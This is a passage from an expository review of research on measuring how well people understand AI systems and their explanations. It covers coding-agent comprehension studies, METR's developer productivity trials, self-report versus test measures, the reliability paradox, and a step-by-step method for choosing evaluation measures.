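Alternatively, the nine may have used a different rule that happened to work. Suppose someone predicts Class A whenever the highlighted stretch is high up on the chart, whether or not it forms a peak. An added peak raises the curve, so this person would be right more often than not. A prediction test can't distinguish two rules that give the same answers to its questions. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to include curves for which the rules give different answers, such as one with a valley high up on the chart.

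The prediction test also measured how usable the heatmaps were, as well as what people had learned. The heatmaps on the test curves had the same correctness as those on the training curves, so someone with 55% correct heatmaps who had worked out the rule could still fail because the highlighting was in the wrong place. The random walk also sometimes partly hid the feature, so even a person who applied the rule perfectly might not have got every answer right. If the researchers had given all four groups fully correct heatmaps in the test, they could have separated what people had learned from how usable their heatmaps were.

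The descriptions had a similar problem at the lower levels. A displaced heatmap partly highlighted stretches where the curve was merely rising or falling, and a person who reported this faithfully was marked wrong, even though they had understood the heatmap and it was the heatmap that was misleading about the classifier. This scoring is fair for evaluating heatmaps, which are meant to show what the classifier uses, but it would be unfair for judging how well a person can read them.

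A person who only needs to predict a system's next decision does not need to state its rule, though predicting the system's decisions does not guarantee better decisions, as the nutrition aid showed. But an auditor might predict a lending system's decisions accurately while believing that it uses income when it uses postcode. That auditor would report the wrong reason and could overlook discrimination.

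The simulated classifier never made a mistake, so people had no flawed rule to discover. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to test whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals a flawed rule.

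## Programmers' understanding of code written by AI agents

In the experiment with curves and heatmaps, people's ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to how well they predicted the classifier. Ratings were a better guide to understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which compared what programmers who used a coding agent said they understood with what they could show. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code on request. People who work with one can finish a program without writing any of it, so a working program is no longer good evidence that they understand it.

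### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

Fifty-four computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Players placed two symbols per turn on a board of 25 squares, and the first to fill a whole row or column won. The students had up to 50 minutes to complete three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's rules.

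The researchers randomly gave half of the students an agent that changed the files directly, summarised its changes and let the student accept or reject them. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

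A language model checked each game against 15 requirements, such as whether turns alternated correctly. Its verdicts almost always matched those of a researcher who marked 20 of the games by hand. People who used an agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner.

### Questions about each person's own code

Studies of how people understand programs usually give everyone the same code and questions. In this study, each student had different code, so a language model wrote 12 questions for each student. The students had not known they would be questioned, and they answered without seeing their code, except for snippets included in some questions.

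Six questions tested recall. In three, students picked the names that appeared in their code from a list that also contained invented ones. In the other three, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one that was theirs. For example, one snippet might draw the board row by row, and the other might go through all 25 squares as a single list.

The other six questions tested reasoning about a snippet on the screen. Three asked about the snippet's purpose or how it worked, and three asked what would happen if it changed. In many of the games, the JavaScript updated the text showing whose turn it was by looking for an element named "status". If someone renamed that element only in the HTML file, the text would never update.

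When the researchers checked the questions, the answer keys were correct for 94% to 100% of the recall questions, depending on the type of question and the group, and for all 40 reasoning questions in a first sample. Two students who had not seen the code tried 12 of the recall questions and got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not obviously give the answers away. The researchers also compared questions from the two groups side by side and found no difference in difficulty.

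| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59* |
| Which of these snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87* |
| What is the purpose of this snippet? | 63% | 86% | 0.83* |
| What would happen if it changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

*Statistically significant difference.

The four rows average about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues report an overall effect of more than 0.8 standard deviations.

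The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, where agent users did little better than guessing. Recognition is partly a test of memory. A person who typed a loop will probably recognise it, but a person can also read and understand a loop without remembering which of two equivalent forms it took. The questions about purpose are better evidence of understanding, and agent users did much worse on those too.

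Agent users did about as well as chatbot users at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The questions can't have been very easy, since chatbot users got a quarter of them wrong, a larger share than they missed on the questions about purpose. Each person answered three such questions, so the data are also consistent with a real gap of up to about 18 points.

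Agent users scored significantly lower on comprehension than chatbot users, even when the researchers adjusted for how complete each student's game was. They made this adjustment because chatbot users might have scored higher by finishing less of the game and so getting simpler questions. They used a regression, which estimates how strongly several factors predict an outcome when the others are held constant, and found that completeness had little bearing on comprehension. Code length may explain part of the gap. Agent users had 125 lines of JavaScript on average, compared with 83 for chatbot users, so they had more to keep track of. Among agent users, those with shorter files tended to understand their code better.

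### Ratings that matched the test

Before the quiz, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how my code works". Chatbot users averaged 4.2, and agent users rated their understanding lower. An evaluator would have reached the same conclusion about the two tools from either the ratings or the quiz alone.

The ratings also reflected differences between students. In Balepur and colleagues' data, students who rated their understanding one point higher on the five-point scale scored about 12 percentage points higher on the quiz on average, with a margin of error from 7 to 16 (a coefficient of 0.47 with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Students also rated how easily they could add features to their code without AI tools. Each additional point on this rating was associated with a score about 17 percentage points higher (a coefficient of 0.69) on a later test, in which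 they added features with only the chatbot to help them.

As correlations, these results are about 0.58 and 0.47, compared with a maximum of 0.43 among people who saw fully correct heatmaps. However, Balepur and colleagues calculated their results for both groups together. If chatbot users understood more and rated themselves higher, some correlation would appear even if nobody could tell whether they understood more than others with the same tool.

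A rough calculation shows how much this matters. When two equal groups differ by *d* standard deviations on a measure, the correlation between group and measure is

d / √(d² + 4).

If the groups differed by one standard deviation on both the ratings and the quiz, group would correlate 0.45 with each measure, and the group difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20 between ratings and scores. An overall correlation of 0.58 would then require a correlation of about 0.48 among students with the same tool. This problem does not arise with the later test, because the two groups had similar scores on it.

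When students rated their own understanding, they may have relied partly on their sense of their general ability. Those who did better on a web programming quiz at the start of the study also understood their code better, whichever tool they used. A student who knows JavaScript well could give a high rating without thinking much about this particular program. The rating would still help an evaluator identify who understood the code, but it would be less sensitive to the tool's effect on understanding.

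### Preferring the tool that leaves one knowing less

Students found the agent more helpful and less demanding than the chatbot, and they preferred it for future tasks. Even those who had used only the chatbot in the study rated their preference for an agent at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. They rated switching between the agent and the chatbot at 4.1.

The students recognised that they understood less with the agent, but they wanted it anyway because it was quick and easy. One asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it. People can therefore prefer a system that they believe they understand less well. An evaluator who took the students' preference as a sign of understanding would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and one who merged the two into a single "user rating" would have lost their accurate judgement of their own understanding.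 With the nutrition aid, by contrast, people mostly considered the ingredient lists more helpful even though they caught fewer errors with them.

### When better code hides weaker understanding

After the quiz, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to colour the two players' symbols, add a reset button and add a way to win by taking all four corners. Everyone used the chatbot for this task, so nobody could hand the work to an agent. Only 16% said they had expected to have to change their code.

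This looks like a more practical test of understanding than a quiz, but a student's score depended on how good the code was as well as on how well the student understood it. Agent users started with more complete games, and the two groups' scores hardly differed. An evaluator who used only this test might have concluded that agents do not affect understanding.

The scoring made this worse because six of the 12 requirements counted as failed if the game had no code for placing symbols or for detecting a win. A chatbot user who understood everything but had not finished the first task might have had to build the missing part before earning those points.

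Balepur and colleagues used regression again to separate the two influences. They first predicted extension scores from

group + background knowledge + (group × background knowledge),

where the last term allows background knowledge to matter more with one tool than with the other. This explained only 5% of the variation in scores. They then added each student's score on the first task and on the comprehension quiz. Both were significantly related to how well students extended their code, and the share of variation explained rose to 34% according to the paper's text, or 22% according to a figure caption.

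A simpler model, a path model, divides the agent's effect on the extension score into separate routes. To calculate the effect through comprehension, the researchers multiplied the agent's effect on comprehension by the effect of comprehension on the extension score. For example, if an agent lowers comprehension by 17 points, and each comprehension point adds 1.2 points to the extension score, this route lowers the extension score by about 20 points.

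| Route from using an agent to the extension score | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More complete starting code | +17.7* |
| Weaker comprehension | −20.4* |
| Everything else | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

*Statistically significant.

The two main effects nearly cancel out. The total is also imprecise, with a margin of error from −16 to +24 points, so the study can't show that agents make no difference to how well people extend their code.

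The figure for comprehension is less certain than the quiz gap because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but could not randomly assign comprehension. Students who understood their code better may also have been more skilled or more motivated, and adjusting for a 12-question background quiz accounts for only part of that. Students could also read their code during the extension task, so some agent users may have learned then what they had not understood earlier.

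### Learning a new library with AI help

An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions on the same material. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software developers who were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the developers then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

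This experiment measured what developers had learned about the library, not whether they understood the code they had submitted. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

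Pilot studies had revealed two problems with the comparison. The original version had five tasks, and people with AI could complete more of them, so they would have seen more of the concepts on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin therefore cut the tasks to two. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce.

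Ratings and test scores agreed here too. Developers who had worked without AI scored higher on the quiz and rated their learning higher on a seven-point scale. This is weaker support for self-report, because Shen and Tamkin do not compare individual ratings with individual scores, and because the developers gave their ratings after the quiz, which may have shown some of them how little they had learned. However, the two groups found the quiz about equally difficult, so its perceived difficulty would not easily explain why they rated their learning differently. The difficulty ratings also did not reflect the 17-point gap between the groups' scores.

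Several AI users wrote that they regretted not paying more attention. One said they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the developers knew from the start that there would be a quiz, so even people who expected a test sometimes relied on the assistant instead of thinking for themselves.

Screen recordings showed large differences in how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of how students reviewed the agent's changes. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension quiz, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another request.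 These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. The students who accepted changes file by file had also known more about web programming beforehand.

### Why people may judge their understanding better than their speed

Programmers have been much less accurate about how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They predicted that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable.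 Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to record how long each task took. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither estimate rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit.

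In the first trial, developers recorded their own working times, and the researchers calculated the 19% from those records. The developers misjudged the *effect* of AI, which meant comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise. They did each task only once, so they had to imagine the second time and then average over many tasks. METR (2026), reporting on a later survey of AI use, names difficulty with complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with surveys. It is therefore too simple to conclude that people know what they understand but not how long they take.

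Balepur and colleagues asked students only how well they understood a program they had just finished, which is much easier to judge. Students could check by trying to recall what one of its functions did. The researchers found the agent's effect by comparing the two groups' answers. If they had asked agent users by what percentage the agent had reduced their understanding, the answers might have been as poor as the developers' estimates.

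The two studies also tested self-report differently. The correlation between students' ratings and scores would stay the same if every rating were a point too high. METR compared the developers' average estimate of AI's benefit with a measured percentage. If every developer overestimated the benefit by the same amount, the average would be wrong by that amount, even if the estimates correctly showed which developers had gained most.

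People may also judge both their understanding and their speed by how much effort the work took. Agents leave them with less to do, and one student who used the agent reported not having to think at all. Someone who notices this can correctly infer that they know less about the code. They may also infer that the work went faster, which was wrong in METR's first trial. Neither study tested this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to vary how much effort a tool requires while holding the time constant.

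## Why ratings and tests agree in some cases and not in others

Programmers judged their understanding of their own code fairly accurately, but people who used the nutrition aid caught fewer errors with the explanations they preferred. The table compares all eight cases. The chocolate inspectors did not rate their understanding, so the row on eye movements describes the people who read news articles with AI labels.

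| Case | What people rated | What researchers tested | Did they agree? | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Demands on attention, attention available, understanding | Memory of the situation during a freeze | Seldom | The rating mixes understanding with workload and confidence |
| Rules about aliens | Difficulty of each question | Response time and accuracy | Mostly, when the rules changed | People rated an effort they had just made |
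| Nutrition aid | Trust, preference, helpfulness | Decisions when the system was wrong | No | Liking an explanation differs from catching errors with it |
| Pension advice | Satisfaction with the AI agent; value of the practice and explanations | Errors in choosing a claiming age | Not for satisfaction with the agent; partly for the others | Enjoying the agent differs from learning, and people had seen their errors |
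| Robot plans | Confidence in each answer; preferred format | Judging whether rules guaranteed a win | Hardly | Overlooking a losing plan feels the same as there being none |
| News with AI labels | Workload | Eye movements | For article topics, but not for labels | A longer look can have several causes |
| Curves and heatmaps | Satisfaction and understanding | Predicting a classifier | For the best and worst heatmaps; weakly for individuals | Many people were guessing, so their scores differed mostly by luck |
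| Code written with AI | Understanding of one's own code | Quiz on that code | Yes | The question was specific and about recent work |

Agreement can mean that ratings and tests rank designs the same way, as they did for the best and worst heatmaps. It can also mean that people who rate themselves higher score higher, as was true among the programmers. An explanation for one kind of agreement may not apply to the other.

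### Satisfaction and prediction are different things

People who are asked how satisfied they are have no reason to report how well they can predict a system. The cases support this explanation best, because in two of them the same people gave more than one rating, and some ratings matched the test better than others. In the pension study, people's errors had almost no correlation with their satisfaction with the agent, but a moderate correlation with their satisfaction with the practice section. The programming students preferred the agent even though they rated their understanding lower with it.

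It can still be hard to establish that two measures disagree. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict whether a simulated app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. In training, people made 40 predictions and saw the app's answer after each. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

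| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, but they did not predict significantly better. Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation between subjective and objective measures. However, counterfactual explanations scored highest on all three measures. Their lead over causal explanations in the prediction test was 2.2 points, with a margin of error from about −1.5 to +6 points, so they may have improved both ratings and predictions, with the difference clearer in the ratings. They also led to significantly better predictions than the control descriptions did.

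The causal explanations are a better candidate for a disagreement between ratings and tests. They had the lowest ratings, but people who read them predicted at least as well as the control group. Neither the ratings nor the predictions differed significantly from the control group's. Warren and colleagues suggest that people learned nothing new from a causal sentence, whereas a counterfactual gave them another value to compare. If so, people had good reason to be dissatisfied with the causal explanations.

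Earlier results on counterfactual and similar explanations are mixed. Some of the studies that Warren and colleagues review found that people made better predictions with such explanations than with none. In another, people used a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Those who read rules contrasting its advice with an alternative rated their understanding higher than people given no explanations did. But they predicted the app's advice no better, and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Their ratings were of understanding, not satisfaction, so the mismatch can't easily be explained by the ratings and the prediction test being about different things.

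### Judging understanding from cues

People may be unable to observe their own understanding directly. They might instead infer it from cues, such as how easily a text reads (which psychologists call fluency) or how familiar its format is.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, so when asked for a cause, they name one that seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

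In another of their experiments, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted much the same effect as those readers reported. Someone who says an explanation helped them is making a similar claim about cause and effect.

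Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know their emotions and plans better than an observer does. The distinction between reporting an experience and judging an effect fits some of the results. In the alien experiments, people reported how hard a question had been, which is an experience, and their answers largely followed response times. METR asked developers how much time AI had saved, which is an effect, and they were wrong even about its direction. But the two studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

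The stocking study also has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right to name another as more important. Nisbett and Wilson also mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

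*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse the decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that they compared the four pairs and chose the last one, without knowing why its position made it attractive. On this view, the study shows that people don't know a cause of their choice, but it does not show that they are unaware of how they decide.

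Nisbett and Wilson proposed that, to show self-knowledge, people's reports should be more accurate than the guesses of outsiders who know only the general situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, people reported which facts had influenced their judgement of someone's intelligence. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' true effects, but observers' guesses correlated 0.98. The accuracy of the reports was therefore no evidence that people had special access to their own thinking, since observers could work out the answer without it.

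More recent experiments met this standard. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes or films, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's method from their choices. Accuracy varied considerably, but many people described their method very accurately, and participants were on average more accurate than informed outside observers. This result counts against a general distrust of self-report, though the studies tested whether people know how they make choices, which is different from knowing how well they understand a machine.

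The same standard could help test whether cues explain ratings of understanding. Researchers could show an explanation to outsiders and have them guess how well its users would say they understood the system. If the outsiders' guesses matched the users' ratings at least as well as the users' test scores did, the ratings would probably reflect the explanation's appearance.

Familiarity with a format may explain two of the cases. People who checked robot plans tended to prefer English text to symbols, and readers of cancer-risk explanations rated short sentences above SHAP charts. The preferred format did not lead to significantly better test results in either case. The illusion of explanatory depth also suggests that people mistake familiarity for knowledge. But the formats differed in more than fluency, or how easy they are to read, and the cancer-risk comparison also changed the method of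 explanation. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the content constant, for example by changing only the typeface. Until then, fluency is a plausible guess about why ratings and tests agree in some of the eight cases and not in others.

### Specific questions about recent work

The programmers could check their understanding of a program they had just finished, whereas people asked how an AI system decides may not know what there is to understand. Timing may also matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate over time, because people forget what influenced them and give a plausible explanation instead.

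The programmers' ratings fit this explanation, and so do the difficulty ratings that people gave after every question in the alien experiments. The programmers also seem to have used a better cue than whether their program worked, since agent users had more complete games than chatbot users but rated their understanding lower.

Ratings can still differ from test results when the question is specific and recent. People who checked robot plans rated their confidence in each answer, and their ratings were only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Agreement may depend on whether people can notice their own failures. A programmer who can't remember what a function does notices the gap, but someone who has found one winning plan and overlooked a losing one has no sign that they missed anything.

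This explanation, too, remains a guess. The studies used different people, systems and tests, so the specificity of the questions was only one of many differences between them. An experiment could test the explanation by asking the same people both a general question about the system and specific questions about cases they had just seen, then comparing each kind of rating with their scores on the same test.

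### Evidence from having been tested

People who have just taken a test have something to base their ratings on, especially if they know their score. The cases clearly support the point about scores. In two of the studies on explanations that people rate highly, taking the test left participants' ratings largely unchanged, but seeing the results lowered them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately where they have learned explicit rules and receive continuing feedback. Their example was car mechanics, who should know fairly well which signs they use to tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault.

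Ratings can agree with test scores even when people haven't been tested yet, though, since the programmers rated their understanding before the quiz. Seeing one's score also doesn't guarantee close agreement, as a study at the Georgia Institute of Technology shows. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 online workers answer 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong on five of them. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation and an eighth saw none. Everyone saw the correct answer and a running score after each question. At the end, they rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" and "The explanations were useful".

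People with higher ratings tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15. The paper describes the relationship as strong, citing a p-value of 0.01, but a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no relationship, not how strong the relationship is. The two measures shared about 2% of their variation, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.26. Unreliable measures probably lowered the observed correlation, but even if the test's reliability were only 0.5 and the questionnaire's 0.8, correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.24.

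Questionnaire scores differed between the kinds of explanation. Out of a possible 210 points, counterfactual explanations averaged 177, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145. The probabilities scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Neither accuracy nor the number of times people accepted the agent's advice differed significantly between the groups. With about 36 people per group, however, the study could have missed moderate differences in accuracy.

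The weak correlation does not necessarily mean the questionnaire failed, because its statements were about the agent and its explanations, while the test consisted of common-sense questions that people could often answer alone. Someone could ignore the agent, score well and truthfully report that they had not understood its reasoning. Silva and colleagues therefore provide evidence that their questionnaire is related to how well people decide with an agent's help, but not that it measures how well people understand the agent.

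### The defence of self-report

Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that in many situations self-report is better than tasks that infer people's thoughts and feelings from their response times, errors or choices. The best known of these tasks is the Implicit Association Test, used to study racial attitudes among other things. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, summarises three advantages that Corneille and Gawronski claim for self-report: it gives more consistent results, better predicts both deliberate and spontaneous behaviour, and can cover more complex subjects.

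This argument does not show that ratings of understanding are better than tests of it. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, say that they did not mean it to apply to all performance tasks, or to everything that uses response times. It does not carry over to tests of understanding because attitudes and abilities differ. A person can simply state an attitude, so a task that infers it from split-second differences is less direct than a rating. For the ability to predict a system, the rating is less direct, because a prediction test observes the ability itself. Their argument is still a reason not to assume that a measure is better just because it records behaviour. For example, the eye-movement models could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

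Dang and colleagues give three reasons, besides unreliable tasks, why self-report and behavioural measures correlate weakly. Tasks present unusual material under controlled conditions, while questionnaires cover everyday life. Tasks record performance, while questionnaires record people's perception of it. Tasks also usually measure what people can do when they try their best, while questionnaires measure what they typically do.

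Ratings and tests may disagree when people have an ability they are not inclined to use. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities did about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy, but described themselves as much less empathetic. They could apparently recognise what others felt but were not inclined to. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control, where ratings and tasks seem to measure different aspects of it.

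The difference between best and typical performance could matter for explanations too. A quiz may show that someone can use an explanation when they concentrate, even though they usually skip it at work. A low rating from that person might accurately describe their normal use. In most of the eight cases, however, people rated the same session in which they were tested, so that difference can't explain much of the disagreement there. The difference between performance and people's perception of it applies more widely, but it mostly restates the problem rather than explaining it.

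### The reliability paradox

Like the Stroop task, a quiz that compares explanations can show a clear effect but rank people poorly. Suppose four people take a quiz with each of two explanations, A and B. They score 12, 8, 11 and 9 points higher with B. A month later, they repeat the comparison and score 11, 11, 9 and 9 points higher with B. The average gain is 10 points both times, and everyone gains at least 8, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that B is better. But the correlation between the two sets of gains is zero, so the first set doesn't predict who will benefit most in the second session.

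The formula for reliability shows why this happens. If practice effects are left out,

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed gains that comes from real, lasting differences between people, and the rest is error variance, which comes from chance. Suppose the average gain is 10 points, the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 16. The reliability is 4 / 20 = 0.20. The standard deviation of the observed gains is √20, or about 4.5 points, so the average gain is 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. If the variance between people were 64 instead, the reliability would rise to 64 / 80 = 0.80, but the standard deviation would grow to 8.9 points and the same average gain would be only 1.1 standard deviations. Larger differences between people therefore make it easier to rank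 them but harder to compare designs.

*The reliability paradox* gives an example from the flanker task, where people indicate which way an arrow points while other arrows point the same way or the opposite way. Opposing arrows slow nearly everyone down. In one sample tested three weeks apart, response times had a reliability of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with opposing ones. The difference between the two times, which measures how much the opposing arrows slow a person down, had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtracting one time from the other removes most of the differences in people's general speed, but chance variation in both times remains.

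The same people also filled in a questionnaire on impulsive behaviour. The reliability of the questionnaire's five scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the paper's three samples, which supports the claim that self-report often gives more consistent scores than behavioural tasks. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, as when someone overestimates their understanding by the same amount every month.

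Redesigning a task can sometimes overcome the reliability paradox. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments in which redesigned decision-conflict tasks gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials per task. The new versions encouraged people to process the conflicting information instead of ignoring it.

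### Comparing explanations and assessing one operator

A quiz can be good enough to compare two explanations but far too short to establish whether a particular operator understands a system. Comparing explanations requires an accurate average score for each, while judging an operator requires an accurate score for that person. Suppose an operator would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a quiz of 20 equally hard questions, their score would usually fall anywhere from about 50% to 90% by luck alone. If 50 such people took the quiz, luck would typically change their average by only about 1.4 percentage points.

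Low reliability does not become harmless just because an evaluator is comparing groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, criticise researchers who assume that it does. When each person sees both explanations, small differences between people make the effect easier to detect. When separate groups see different explanations, chance variation in individual scores hides part of the difference:

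observed d = true d × √reliability.

Chance spreads out the scores, which makes the gap between the groups smaller in standard deviations, although on average the gap in points stays the same. If the true difference is 0.8 standard deviations and the test's reliability is 0.25, an evaluator can expect to observe a difference of only 0.4. By the standard formula that Karvelis and Diaconescu use, a study would then need about 196 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 49 if the test were perfectly reliable. A small study with a short quiz can therefore easily miss a real benefit that ratings detect, because ratings are often more reliable. This may explain some apparent disagreements between ratings and tests, possibly including the one in the study of the drink-driving app.

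The correlation between people's ratings and their scores is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanation with higher ratings is the better one. In the Georgia Tech study, people who gave higher ratings did slightly better on the test, but ratings differed between kinds of explanation whose test scores did not differ significantly. With the heatmaps, people's ratings were only weakly related to their scores, yet the fully correct heatmaps had both higher ratings and higher scores than the worst ones. To find out whether ratings can replace a test when choosing between explanations, researchers would have to compare many pairs of explanations and count how often the one with higher ratings also has higher scores.

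## How to choose a measure for a given evaluation

Nobody has yet counted how often ratings and tests favour the same explanation, so evaluators can't assume that one can replace the other. They have to work out which measure their own claim requires. The steps below use the example of the bank that sends letters to declined loan applicants.

1. Write down the claim, including who should be able to do what. "Applicants understand our letters" is too vague to test. "Applicants who read the letter can tell how much debt they would have to pay off" is specific enough.
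2. Name the ability that the claim implies. Here it is intervening, or working out which change would produce a wanted outcome.
3. Choose a task that needs this ability and that people cannot do without the explanation. Most people would guess that paying off debt helps, so the bank should ask about amounts: would 2,000 euros be enough, or 6,000?
4. Check that a ground truth exists. The bank can run its system on the changed application. It can't find out whether a declined applicant would have repaid the loan.
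5. Add a control. Some applicants could get a letter with only the decision, and others a placebic letter stating that the application did not meet the bank's criteria.
6. Decide in advance which measure settles the matter if they conflict. For this claim it is the test. If the bank waits for the results, it may pick whichever measure favours the letter it already likes.

Explainability researchers often neglect the first step, which is to specify the evaluation's objective. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists underspecified evaluation objectives among the reasons explanations rarely influence real work.

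The third step is often the hardest. In the prediction task with the nutrition aid, people would have done better by ignoring the explanations. The task should also resemble the real one, because results from a proxy task may not apply to it.

The table applies the steps to six common claims.

| Claim | Measure that settles it | Compare with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can predict it | Forward simulation on new cases | Predictions without the explanation | People can answer from general knowledge |
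| Reviewers will catch its errors | Share of wrong outputs rejected and of right ones accepted | Reviewers who see no explanation, and reviewers who work alone | Too few wrong outputs in the test |
| It is quick to read | Time to a correct answer, together with accuracy | Another format with the same content | Readers trade accuracy for speed |
| People look at the right place | Eye movements towards a target known in advance | The same image without highlights | People look at the target but misjudge it |
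| People will accept it | Use when people are free to stop; before release, preferences and ratings | The tool they use now | People like it but make worse decisions |
| Those affected feel informed | Their own ratings and comments | The usual letter or notice | They feel informed but have misunderstood |

Self-report is the direct measure of whether people feel informed, because nobody can observe that from outside. A bank that claims only that people feel informed by its letters doesn't need a prediction test. It may still want to ask a few factual questions to find out whether the letters reassure people with something false.

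### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

People can fully understand an explanation and still draw conclusions that do not follow from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. A model predicted the risk of a disease from facts such as blood glucose and body mass index. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each fact was overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the facts, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself.

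For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart might show that glucose affects the model's predictions most, but not whether more glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk.

On statements that the explanation settled, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model. On statements that it left open, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

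People found the map and the bar chart easier to understand than the counterfactual and the model. They did understand the content of the map and the chart better, but they also over-read them significantly more often than the counterfactual. An evaluator who used only ease ratings and ordinary comprehension questions would have missed this, because the map and the chart scored higher on both. Confidence ratings would not have revealed it either, because people who over-read the bar chart or the model were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

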